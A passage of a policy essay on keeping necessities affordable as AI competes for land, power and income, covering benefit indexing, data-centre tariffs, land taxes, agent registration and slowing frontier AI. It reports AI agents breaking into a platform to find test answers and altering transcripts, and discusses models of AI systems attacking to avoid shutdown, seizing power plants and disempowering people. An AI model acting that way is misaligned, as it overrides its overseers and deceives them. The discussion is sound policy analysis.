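A payment of $20,000 covers the basket today, but prices change. Most governments adjust pensions and benefits by an index of average consumer prices. That index could fall while the basket gets more expensive.

In the earlier example, fixed resources such as land tripled in price and everything else became 80% cheaper. The cost of the basket rose from $20,000 to $32,000, because half of the original $20,000 went on fixed resources. Suppose the average household spends only a fifth of its money on fixed resources. The official price index would then fall to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 76% of its old level. A $20,000 payment tied to the index would fall to $15,200, less than half the new cost of the basket. Official indexes also tend to give more weight to households that spend more, so a poor tenant's rent has little effect on the index.

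The next table compares this payment with one tied to total output and one tied to rents. All three start at $20,000. The figures show how much of the basket each would cover, with 1.0 meaning exactly enough.

| What happens | Tied to consumer prices | Tied to total output | Tied to rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents and output triple, other prices fall 80% | 0.48 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Rents rise sixfold, output doubles, other prices fall 80% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.94 |
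| Rents fall 40%, output falls 20%, other prices stay the same | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A payment tied to rents covers the basket as long as rents rise at least as fast as other prices. It fails in a slump, when a payment tied to consumer prices does best. A payment tied to output works well if land keeps the same share of income, but not if land becomes the bottleneck.

Growiec and colleagues suggest tying a basic income to output or to capital income, so that it keeps up with the economy. The example of the two states gives a reason for caution, because a constant share of output kept slowing growth, while a fixed basket soon became a trivial cost.

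From 1980 Britain raised its basic state pension only in line with prices, and the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth by the late 2000s. Since 2011 the government has generally raised it by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%. But tying payments to earnings would be dangerous if wages collapsed. US Social Security already has this weakness, because it uses an index of average wages to calculate new retirees' pensions.

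The most direct solution would be to pay people the price of the decent-life basket, recalculated every year. The government would then carry the risk that the price rises faster than output. In the table's middle row, its bill would rise 3.1-fold while output doubled. Funding part of the payment from a tax on land rents would help, because revenue would rise along with the cost.

### Countries with no AI firms to tax

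Countries can benefit from AI that they did not build. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries over the next ten years, according to 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*. One of the economists quoted, Tim Leunig of the London School of Economics, expected the benefits to spread mainly through lower prices. The survey's outlook was less reassuring for countries that sell cheap labour, such as the Philippines, Indonesia and Mexico, according to 林's *英媒調查：AI未來十年推動全球經濟增長 料不會引發大規模失業*.

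Those countries could lose wages and have no AI profits to tax in their place. In Growiec and colleagues' equations, income that goes to foreign owners of chips and AI is lost to a country in exactly the same way as income that autonomous AI systems keep for themselves. Either loss can reduce measured inequality among residents while making them poorer on average.

Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers receive 20 and owners of capital 80. If foreigners or AI systems own three-quarters of the capital, they receive 60 and residents keep 40, half from wages and half from capital. A 50% tax on residents' capital income would raise 10. The same tax on all capital income earned in the country would raise 40, if the government could collect it before the money left.

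A state that taxes foreign owners may face resistance from their governments. Canada, for example, dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Taxing an AI system that owns itself need not hurt anyone abroad, but the system might be harder to find or force to pay.

Irwin and colleagues' token tax would collect money where customers use AI, even if the computers are in another country. Many countries already charge value-added tax on digital services from abroad, so they have the basic systems to collect it. But the tax could raise little. If a country produced $3,000 a person each year and spent a fifth of that on foreign AI, a 25% tax would raise $150 a person, or 0.75% of a $20,000 basket. Even if the basket cost a quarter as much at local prices, the tax would cover only 3% of it.

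A tax on AI use also sends the money to the customer's country rather than the one that lost the jobs. Call centres and other outsourcing firms employ nearly two million people in the Philippines and earn about $40 billion a year, largely from American clients. If those clients switched to AI, the United States would collect the token tax.

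## Should land, energy and other necessities be set aside for people?

A cash payment helps people only if they can buy what they need with it. When richer bidders push up the price of something scarce, a government can set some of it aside for people. For example, it might keep homes off the open market or give households first claim on electricity. Whether this works better than cash depends mainly on whether producers can make more of the scarce good.

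Suppose a region has a fixed supply of 100 units of electricity a year. People spend 300 on electricity and AI firms spend 700, whatever the price. The price is then 10 a unit, and people get 30 units. The table shows what happens when AI firms start spending 7,000.

| | Price per unit | Units for people | Units for AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| After the boom, no policy | 73 | 4 | 96 |
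| People get twice as much money to spend | 76 | 8 | 92 |
| People get ten times as much money to spend | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Government reserves 30 units for people at the old price | 10 for people, 100 for AI firms | 30 | 70 |

Doubling people's money barely helps, because AI firms still outspend them by more than ten to one. Reserving 30 units of power for people restores their supply without any payment. Sellers still earn 7,300 in total, as they do with no policy, and the cost falls on AI firms, which get 27% less power for their money.

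Giving people cash can work as well as reserving goods for them if the money comes from the rival bidders. A 30% tax on what AI firms spend, paid out to people, would guarantee people at least 30 units however much the firms' budgets grew. Reserving goods is therefore most useful where a government cannot tax the other bidders, perhaps because they are abroad. If new power plants could supply more electricity at 10 a unit, the price would fall back to 10 and people would need neither policy.

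### Cash or food?

Economists have mostly compared cash and goods by studying food aid. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) analysed a Mexican programme in which the government divided about 200 villages into three groups by lottery. Poor households in the first group received a monthly box of food worth about $20, those in the second received a similar sum in cash, and those in the third received nothing. Cash had no detectable effect on prices, while the boxes lowered the prices of the foods in them by 3.7%.

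Nearly all of this effect came from poor, remote villages, where few shops competed and bringing in more food was expensive. In those villages, cash raised total income by 10% and food prices by 1.5%. The boxed foods cost 5% less when people received boxes instead of cash. For people who bought food, these lower prices were worth an extra 14% of the transfer, but they hurt families who grew food to sell.

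Gadenne and Singhal's *The Form of Transfers* (2025) finds the same pattern in other countries. Cash usually leaves local prices unchanged, except in remote places where supply cannot adjust quickly. In one such place in the Philippines, prices rose enough to harm the nutrition of some children whose families did not get the cash. Cash is usually cheaper to deliver, though, by a factor of two to four in one set of four trials.

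Cash is probably the better way to help people buy food in most places. Even in the remote Mexican villages, higher food prices offset at most about 15% of the extra money, because trucks could bring in more rice. City land is different because its supply can't be increased by bringing in more from elsewhere.

### The case against rationing

The usual objection to rationing is that officials don't know who needs what. If everyone gets five units of power, a person who needs two has no use for the rest, while someone who runs a dialysis machine at home goes short. A market price would lead the first person to buy less and leave more for the second. Low prices also give people less reason to conserve. Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab have had free electricity for most years since 1997, and they pump groundwater much faster than rain replaces it.

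In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman compared prices and rationing as ways to get a good in fixed supply to those who need it most. Prices do better when needs differ widely and incomes are similar. Rationing does better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal, because under prices the good would go mostly to the rich. A pensioner bidding against an AI firm for power is an extreme case of unequal incomes. The objection to rationing still holds for phones, clothes and most food, since firms can make more of them.

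### Cheap power for households

Governments can avoid some of these problems by rationing only a basic amount and letting people buy the rest at full price. South Africa has offered poor households 50 free kilowatt-hours a month since 2003, enough for lights and a small television, though many eligible households have never received them. In 2019 Delhi made power free for homes that use up to 200 kilowatt-hours a month. Since the 1970s, California has required utilities to sell each household a baseline amount at a lower price.

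Suppose the price of power triples from 18 to 54 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home that uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $5,832 instead of $1,944. If it could still buy the first 6,000 at the old price, it would pay $3,672. With a secure income of $30,000 and a basket that used to cost $20,000, its slack would fall from 1.5 to 1.38 rather than 1.26. The household would still pay 54 cents for each kilowatt-hour beyond the first 6,000, so it would have as much reason to insulate the attic as it would without the discount.

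Low-priced blocks of electricity are a poorly targeted way to help the poor, because a large poor family can use more power than a rich couple. The economist Severin Borenstein found in 2012 that California's system, in which the price per unit rose with use, redistributed only modest sums and wasted much more than direct payments would have.

### Making data centres pay or bring their own power

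Regulators can also charge more to businesses that compete with households for electricity. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 created a separate price class for data centres and similar customers that use more than 20 megawatts, about as much as a large paper mill. In July 2026 the state's regulator raised Portland General Electric's rates for these customers by 29.7% (Samayoa, 2026, *Oregon approves PGE’s 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law*). Home rates fell by 1.3%, which saves a typical household $1.91 a month. That cut offset less than a quarter of the $8 a month that the utility had added to home bills in April (OPB, 2026, *Portland General Electric to increase data center rates by 29%*).

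The savings may grow. The Oregon Governor's Office reports that data centres' electricity use has risen by about 36% a year since 2021, and that the regulator expects it to grow by 14% a year through 2030 (*Oregon’s POWER Act Delivers Lower Rates for Oregon Families and Businesses*). Texas, Minnesota and South Dakota have also passed laws on large power users, according to Clean Energy Group (2026). In September California's governor signed bills meant to make data centres pay for the infrastructure that serves them and cover more of the cost of wildfires (Lawrence, 2026, *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs*).

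On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a federal law with similar aims, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* describes as the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades. Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* explains that, under the law's rule on local service, a utility may not charge other customers for costs it would have avoided if a new data centre had not been built. The centre's owner has to contribute money or guarantees before work starts, and still owes the balance if the centre closes early. Deals that states have already approved stay in force.

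The federal energy regulator has 90 days to propose matching rules for long-distance power lines, so nobody yet knows how the law will affect electricity bills. The law, which many Native American tribes opposed, also limits who can challenge energy projects in court, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

Data centres can also make power cheaper for everyone by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, but only if regulators make sure customers get the savings. Suppose a utility's yearly costs rise from $100 million to $120 million while its sales rise from 1,000 to 1,500 gigawatt-hours. The average price should fall from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 8 cents. If the utility sets rates using its new costs and its old sales, it will charge 12 cents. Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of doing this in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill.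 Will utilities let them?*

Most of these rules divide the cost of new equipment. They may do less to limit the price of power, because a data centre that pays for every line and substation it needs can still raise the wholesale price for everyone, as in PJM. Rules that require data centres to bring their own supply go further. Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, according to *New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres*, by CRU, the country's energy regulator. Under the policy that CRU adopted in December 2025, new centres must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their maximum demand, and must cover at least 80% of their yearly use with additional Irish renewable projects. These centres will still compete with everyone else for turbines, sites and engineers.

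A rule on who loses power first comes closest to setting electricity aside for people. Pacific Power, another Oregon utility, will be able to cut off new large data centres before homes when extreme weather overloads the grid, according to CafeF's *Bang Oregon buộc các trung tâm dữ liệu AI phải tự trả* (2026). From January 2027, those data centres will also have to cover the full cost of their service (T&D World's *Pacific Power Data Center Tariff*). The largest data centres will pay into a fund that repairs and insulates the homes of poor, elderly and disabled people. The federal law encourages customers to accept interruptions by requiring cheaper transmission for those who do, though it does not set the size of the discount, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners*.

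### Homes outside the market

Governments and non-profits can protect tenants from richer bidders by owning the homes or the land under them. About half of Vienna's residents live in flats that belong to the city or to limited-profit associations, whose rents depend on what the buildings cost rather than on what the richest applicant would pay.

A community land trust sells people houses but keeps the land. The Champlain Housing Trust in Vermont lets sellers keep a quarter of any rise in the home's value. Suppose a family pays $150,000 for a home worth $250,000 on the open market, and home prices then triple. The family can sell for $275,000, which is the price they paid plus a quarter of the $500,000 rise in market value. The next family gets a $750,000 home for that price, but the sellers will struggle to buy anything outside the trust.

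Keeping companies out of the market is not enough to keep necessities affordable. Nearly 80% of Singapore's residents live in government-built flats, which are sold only to people and on 99-year leases. In 2024, about 1,000 of these flats still sold for more than S$1 million each, because families were bidding against richer families.

Capping rents on privately owned homes is riskier, since landlords can take them off the rental market. San Francisco extended rent control to small older buildings in 1994. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found that affected landlords cut the rental housing they offered by 15%, which raised rents across the city by about 5%. Low rents also create queues. In Stockholm, people wait roughly nine years on average for a rent-controlled flat.

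### Zones for people or for machines

A state can reserve land through planning law without buying it. British Columbia has kept about 4.6 million hectares for farming since 1973. The total has hardly changed, but officials have released land in the mild south and added land in the colder north. A government that wanted to keep land for people would need to protect particular places, because a fixed total could be met with land nobody else wanted.

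Growiec and colleagues report that the AI Futures Project proposes restricting AI-run industry to special economic zones. This would keep everywhere else for people by default and give inspectors fewer places to watch. The zones would not have to be very large. Solar farms covering 5% of the world's ice-free land, about 6.5 million square kilometres, could generate 57 terawatts, nearly three times the world's current energy use. But the zones would not stop a shareholder in an AI company from buying up homes outside them.

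Oregon's governor took a smaller step in this direction in August by ending a contract to sell 32 acres of public land for a data centre. The governor also supports pausing new data centres until the legislature passes statewide safeguards.

### Taxing the value of land

A land value tax would let people choose where to live and still share in the value of all land. The government would charge each owner according to what the land would rent for without any buildings. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend this tax on rent, and owners cannot avoid it by moving the land abroad.

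Suppose the land in an economy of ten people rents for 1,000 a year. AI firms hold land that rents for 700, and people hold land that rents for 300, or 30 each on average. The government takes all the rent in tax. If it pays everything out equally, the average person pays 30 and receives 100. If it spends the revenue on other things, the average person pays 30 and receives no payment, and their tax rises as AI firms bid up rents.

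| Total land rent | Average person pays | Receives if all revenue is paid out | Receives if 20% is paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 300 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 200 |

The average person gains as long as the government pays out more than 30% of the revenue, because people hold 30% of the land by value. If it pays out all of it, each person receives the rent on a tenth of all the land, so anyone with a plot worth no more than that can always afford to stay. A widow whose house stands on land that rents for 150 would receive only 100, and would have to find the other 50 or move.

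People who debate AI online have pointed out that a land tax could be dangerous if AI systems set it. The 19th-century American writer Henry George argued that governments should fund themselves from a tax on land. AI systems that agreed with him might tax a flat according to the number of server racks it could hold, which few residents could afford. In one version of the argument, a flat holds several hundred racks. About 30 would be more realistic for 75 square metres, but the tax could still be unaffordable. AI systems that did not care about people might even favour the tax because it would free up the land.

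One reply is that people could hold shares, whose value might grow faster than the tax, but this helps only those who own enough shares. Another is that AI systems would hesitate to take one group's property because other systems could later do the same to them. Young people, for example, do not vote to seize pensioners' savings. But this is partly because they love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and AI systems would have neither motive.

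People have already objected to taxes that rise with the price of their homes. California's house prices soared in the 1970s, and in 1978 voters cut the property tax to 1% of a home's assessed value and limited increases in that value to 2% a year until the next sale. The limit has favoured people who bought long ago over later buyers.

Exempting a basic plot would be safer. Estonia did this in 2013 for the land under owner-occupied homes, up to 1,500 square metres in towns. If the government in the example exempted people's land, it would still collect 700 from AI firms and could pay each person 70. The average person would gain as much as without the exemption. If a later government stopped the payments, people would lose the 70 but still owe no tax on that land.

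Officials would still have to value the land separately from the buildings on it, which Growiec and colleagues note is sometimes difficult.

### Reserved land that people could sell

Setting land aside protects people only while they keep it. Native American tribes lost most of their remaining land after the United States divided it into private plots. Before that, some tribes had let members trade land-use rights among themselves but not sell them to outsiders, according to the Native American news outlet ICT.

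The Dawes Act of 1887 gave plots of up to 160 acres to heads of household. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years and then give the owner full title, including the right to sell. The government declared the remaining land "surplus" and opened it to settlers.

Native land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* gives the loss as more than 86 million acres. Both figures amount to more than 60% of the land held in 1887.

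The government took most of this land, about 60 million acres, as surplus. Private sales account for much of the rest. People who received plots lost about 27 million acres, roughly two-thirds of the land allotted. From 1906, officials could end the trust period early for owners they judged competent. Land that left the trust became taxable, and many owners with little cash lost their plots to tax collectors, creditors or swindlers.

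Selling a permanent claim can look sensible at the time. In the electricity example, a unit cost 10 a year before the boom, so a person might have sold the claim on one unit for 200, enough to buy a unit every year for 20 years at that price. After the boom a unit costs 100 a year, and the 200 would buy only two years of power.

Forbidding sales can also hinder development. Holders of Native land that is still in trust can use it, but they cannot sell it, or develop it without federal approval (UCLA Anderson Review). Banks will not lend against it. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights Without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare trust plots with neighbouring plots that owners could sell, and found that the sellable plots were 13% more likely to be developed.

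A government could avoid part of this cost by letting people lease out their land or sell a year's unused power, while barring them from selling their claim to either. After the boom, someone who sold one year's unit would earn 100 and could still keep the next year's. They would have an income from a scarce resource and could not lose it permanently by selling.

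## Could rules on AI agents keep competition in check?

Reserved land and cheap household power protect people from richer bidders but don't slow the bidders' growth. Governments could also regulate what AI agents may buy, whether they may own property or copy themselves, and how quickly companies may build better ones.

### Agent markets behind a wall

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for markets in which agents trade with one another. They ask whether such a market was designed or grew by accident, and how easily events inside it spread to the human economy, which they call its permeability. People could get nothing out of a sealed market, and agents in a fully open one simply join the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect an open market by default, because no single company or government controls permeability.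 A company that keeps its own agents out of the human economy achieves little if its competitors give theirs ordinary bank accounts.

They want a wall partly to contain crashes like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off share prices within minutes. They think the greatest danger of an open market may be that agents take people's jobs and widen inequality. A wall could also protect slack by limiting how much agents spend on things people need. Agents might pay one another in a separate currency, and the law could limit how much of it they exchange for ordinary money.

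The earlier electricity example shows how this could work. Supply is fixed at 100 units, people spend 300, and AI firms want to spend 7,000.

| Most that AI firms can exchange | Price per unit | Units for people | Units for AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 23 | 77 |
| 2,000 | 23 | 13 | 87 |
| No limit | 73 | 4 | 96 |

The strictest limit gives people the same 30 units as reserving power for them, but it cuts the sellers' income from 7,300 to 1,000, which leaves the government much less to tax. An advantage of this kind of limit is that it covers land, homes and power at once, so officials don't have to list every necessity. However, shareholders want their profits in ordinary money. If the limit applied to dividends, it would shrink the payments from a public fund that owned AI firms. If it didn't, rich shareholders could take out as much ordinary money as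 they liked and bid for the same homes.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent an equal budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. To stop one person from collecting many budgets, the system would need proof that each account belongs to a different human, perhaps through an iris scan. Better agents might still bid more skilfully, and people who refuse to use an agent would need another way to take part.

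### Who answers for an agent?

A limit on what agents may buy works only if someone is penalized for breaking it. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the registers that identify people and companies. States built those registers partly to collect money. The Qin dynasty in China, for example, imposed surnames on its population to make taxation easier.

A government could require every agent to have a registered person or company that is legally responsible for what the agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" foresees very little of what it will do. A government could instead treat agents like corporations, with assets of their own that a court could seize. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need to hold agents themselves accountable as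 well as the people behind them. It compares relying on owners alone to a legal system that, after a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, could punish Wal-Mart but not the employee.

The threat of seizing an agent's assets deters it only if it has enough to lose. Suppose an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating and has a 10% chance of getting caught. Its deposit would have to exceed $100,000 for cheating to lose money on average. If the law required a deposit for every copy, a million copies would tie up $100 billion, so the rule would also make it expensive for agents to multiply.

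Tomašev and colleagues discuss making it illegal to do business with unregistered agents. They would have AI overseers watch transactions, let automated systems freeze suspicious ones, and leave the hardest cases to people. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of licences for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, much like those for human professionals.

A government needs to register AI agents to tax them or limit their purchases, though registration itself gives nobody an income. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes agents with digital wallets and identities independent of any human operator. A government would struggle to fine such an agent, but it could still keep the agent from buying a house, because the sale has to go through a land registry.

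### Banning agents that support themselves

Beren Millidge, who expects AI-run businesses to dilute human owners, wants to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. People would keep control of all long-term plans. Companies could still use agents for limited tasks such as running a business process or organising an event, and regulators could require a human to approve important decisions or at least be able to audit them.

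Millidge thinks companies have little reason to build fully independent agents, since obedient ones are more useful to them. The danger comes from mistakes, hostile people, and firms that gradually give their agents more freedom. Millidge notes that regulation has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering, but expects independent agents to emerge eventually even under strict rules. A ban would only delay them until people could merge with AI.

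The ban also would not solve a large part of the problem for slack. As in Korinek's model, a tenant outbid by a company that reinvests all its profits is no better off if the company's shareholders are human. The ban would help mainly by keeping the profits in human hands, where governments can tax them more easily.

### The case for giving AI systems property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AI systems could own things. They consider AI systems that can plan, have goals people dislike, and are powerful enough to be dangerous. The owners of such systems would want to shut them down or reprogram them, so the systems would have a reason to attack before that happened.

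In the model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A peace treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more to a side than the 5,000 it would gain from a surprise attack. For these contracts to work, the system would need the right to make contracts, own what it earns and sue anyone who damages it.

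People usually value future gains less than present ones, and accounting for this could reverse Salib and Goldstein's result. They leave it out and say that including it would just mean more deals. Suppose the two sides make one deal a day. To someone who discounts the future by 4% a year, an endless series of deals is worth about 28,000 today. At 30% a year, a rate an investor might use in an economy where capital earns 30%, it is worth about 4,200, and attacking becomes the better choice. Trade would be the better choice again if the gains from each deal grew as fast as the economy.

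Peace would not guarantee people a good share either. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning what is left. Each side could then expect 40% from war, so it would accept any peaceful division that gave it more. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose to 90%, people would do better to accept any share above 8% than to fight, and the AI systems would never have to offer more than 28%. In a very rich economy, 8% could still pay for everyone's decent-life basket if people shared it out and land had not become too expensive.

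The argument also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems short of chips to hire people, because people don't need chips to live. Systems short of energy would do better to seize the world's power plants and let people starve. In 2026 the AI industry is short of both chips and power. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI could remove the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion.

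### Would AI systems end up owning everything?

The main objection is that AI systems with property rights would end up owning nearly everything, as Zvi Mowshowitz expects. Some defenders of AI rights accept much of this. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose most of their relative wealth and influence without violence. The blogger Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems that own property would have a reason to respect human property, since a legal system that seized property from humans might later seize it from AI systems too.

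If that is right, people could grow rich as South Koreans have, by trading with larger and richer economies. But South Koreans have their own country, where most Americans don't want to live, so they face little competition from Americans for land. AI systems would be bidding for land where people already live.

A government could let AI systems own money, software and chips but not land or homes. The Philippines has a similar rule for foreigners. Its constitution reserves private land for citizens and for companies that are at least 60% Filipino-owned, and a law has banned using locals as front buyers since 1936. The need for that law suggests that people would also use front buyers to get round a ban on AI ownership. Foreigners can still lease land in the Philippines, so the rule limits who can collect rent but doesn't stop foreigners from pushing it up.

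Other possible compromises include capping how much an AI system may own and denying property rights to new copies. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems keep their rights only as long as they do not use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. A similar condition could cover buying up land. But the rights are supposed to keep AI systems peaceful, and each condition a government added would make the rights worth less to those systems.

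### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, describes three stages in Amodei's plan: independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement that includes China.

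Amodei followed this in November with five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and the government could block its training as well as its release. Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI systems can help build their successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could work on the next one. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

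Critics see this as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic already set the pace, so they don't need anyone's permission. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that start-ups could not afford to comply and that METR, one of the evaluators, has ties to Anthropic through its funders. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

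Amodei answers that only a law can bind companies that refuse to cooperate. His argument matters more as rivals get closer to the leaders, and Sacks's objection is strongest while two companies are well ahead.

An AI cartel would have some benefits for unaugmented people. In the earlier room-tidying example, a person could charge at most a tenth of what an hour of the AI's time cost, so expensive AI would support wages. The cartel's profits would also be easier to tax than the benefits of low prices. But people would pay more for whatever AI produced, and the profits would help them only if the government taxed those profits.

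Korinek and Suh's model gives a rough idea of what a waiting period could do for wages. In their simulations, wages collapse if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by more than 18% a year. Suppose it is shrinking by 25% a year and automation keeps pace with new models. If a new generation arrives every four months, adding a 75-day wait to each would slow the decline to about 15% a year, and wages would keep rising. If a new generation arrives once a year, the same wait would slow the decline only to about 21%, and wages would still collapse. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies could keep doing research with older models and customers could keep automating with the ones they had.

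Slower progress would give utilities time to build power plants and a public fund time to grow. It would do little to hold down rents or power prices in the meantime, because Amodei's limits don't cap how many copies of existing models companies can run. It would also delay the wealth that would make a floor cheap to fund.

### When rivals do not hold back

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Sacks warned that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*).

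How much a state loses by holding back depends largely on whether the restraint is temporary. Suppose two equal economies would each grow by 30% a year. If one stops growing for six weeks, its rival stays 3% larger. A one-year pause leaves the rival 30% larger. But if a permanent rule cuts one economy's growth to 25% a year, its rival will be 1.5 times as large after ten years and three times as large after 28. These gaps would be wider if AI progress sped up and the leader pulled away.

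Some rules depend much less than others on what rivals do.

| Rule | Would it work if other countries refused to join? |
|---|---|
| Keeping AI buyers out of land and homes | Mostly, because the land is at home |
| Registering agents that trade in the country | Mostly, because local banks and courts can turn others away |
| Limiting how much agents can exchange | Partly, because AI firms can move abroad |
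| Banning agents that support themselves | Partly, because they can run on foreign computers |
| Slowing frontier models | Very little, because rivals would keep building |

The rules that protect people's homes most directly are the easiest for a country to adopt alone. Slowing AI itself would require an agreement with other countries. Amodei has called for verifiable agreements, according to The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026).

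New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count missiles, but copies of an AI model are much harder to count because a single file can start any number of them. Inspectors checking AI would have to track chips and electricity instead. A 100-megawatt data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much power as about 80,000 American homes. But a banned training run inside a larger, legal data centre would look like ordinary work from outside, so inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing.

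Inspectors could not rely on records that AI systems could change. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, then altered transcripts of what they had done, according to The American Conservative. Inspectors would also need access to information that AI companies guard as trade secrets, so each country would have to let a rival's inspectors see some of its most valuable technology. Hadfield and Koh note that governments don't yet know what they should be regulating.

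Better training methods would make cheating easier every year. If the computing needed to train the same model fell by two-thirds each year, a run that took 100 megawatts when the agreement began would take about 1.2 megawatts four years later. That is as much power as 1,000 homes use, and inspectors could easily miss it.

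## What would keep these protections in force?

A law that guarantees people an income or reserves homes for them can fail as quietly as a treaty on AI can. A later government can repeal it, underfund it or stop enforcing it. How likely this is depends partly on why governments look after people now.

### Why governments need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people influence economies and governments through their work as well as through their votes and purchases. They think the work may matter more than the votes, though its influence is hard to see because no country has ever managed without workers.

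Workers pay most taxes, so a government gains from educating them and keeping them healthy. Soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces did not shoot. Officials and judges can also soften a cruel rule when they apply it. If AI systems earned the revenue, guarded the streets and decided the cases, a government could neglect people at much less risk to itself.

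This could happen without any AI system wanting power. Firms and governments would replace people because it was cheaper, and those that held back would fall behind their rivals. People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford basic needs. Household slack would not show the early stage, because a person's ratio is the same whether or not the government paying their income still needs them.

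A basic income could even weaken people's position. A government needs people's cooperation when it relies on their taxes, but a basic income would make them rely on the government. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution solves the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state.

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, described where this might lead. Citizens who produce nothing would become a cost and could improve their lot only by campaigning for larger payments. If 30% or 40% of the population had all day to block roads, he said, a government might restrict protest just to keep functioning.

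People would also have a reason to turn on one another. Someone who earns money by making something takes nothing from their neighbours, but if everyone lives on a fixed pot of payments, one group can get more only if others get less. Governments would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and people who refuse to upgrade could easily be the lowest priority.

Duvenaud admits that the argument has gaps. The total to be shared might grow, in which case campaigning could help everyone, and people might keep collecting a small rent forever. He expects the worst pressure to come late, once growth has made land or power scarce again.

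### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend little on their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, note that governments funded mainly by oil or minerals often neglect schools and health because educated citizens would add little to their revenue. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, since it could also replace the remaining workers and soldiers and would never run out.

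One of their examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak evidence. It has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and the World Bank blames the poverty on war, instability and authoritarian rule.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received just over $8,000 a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

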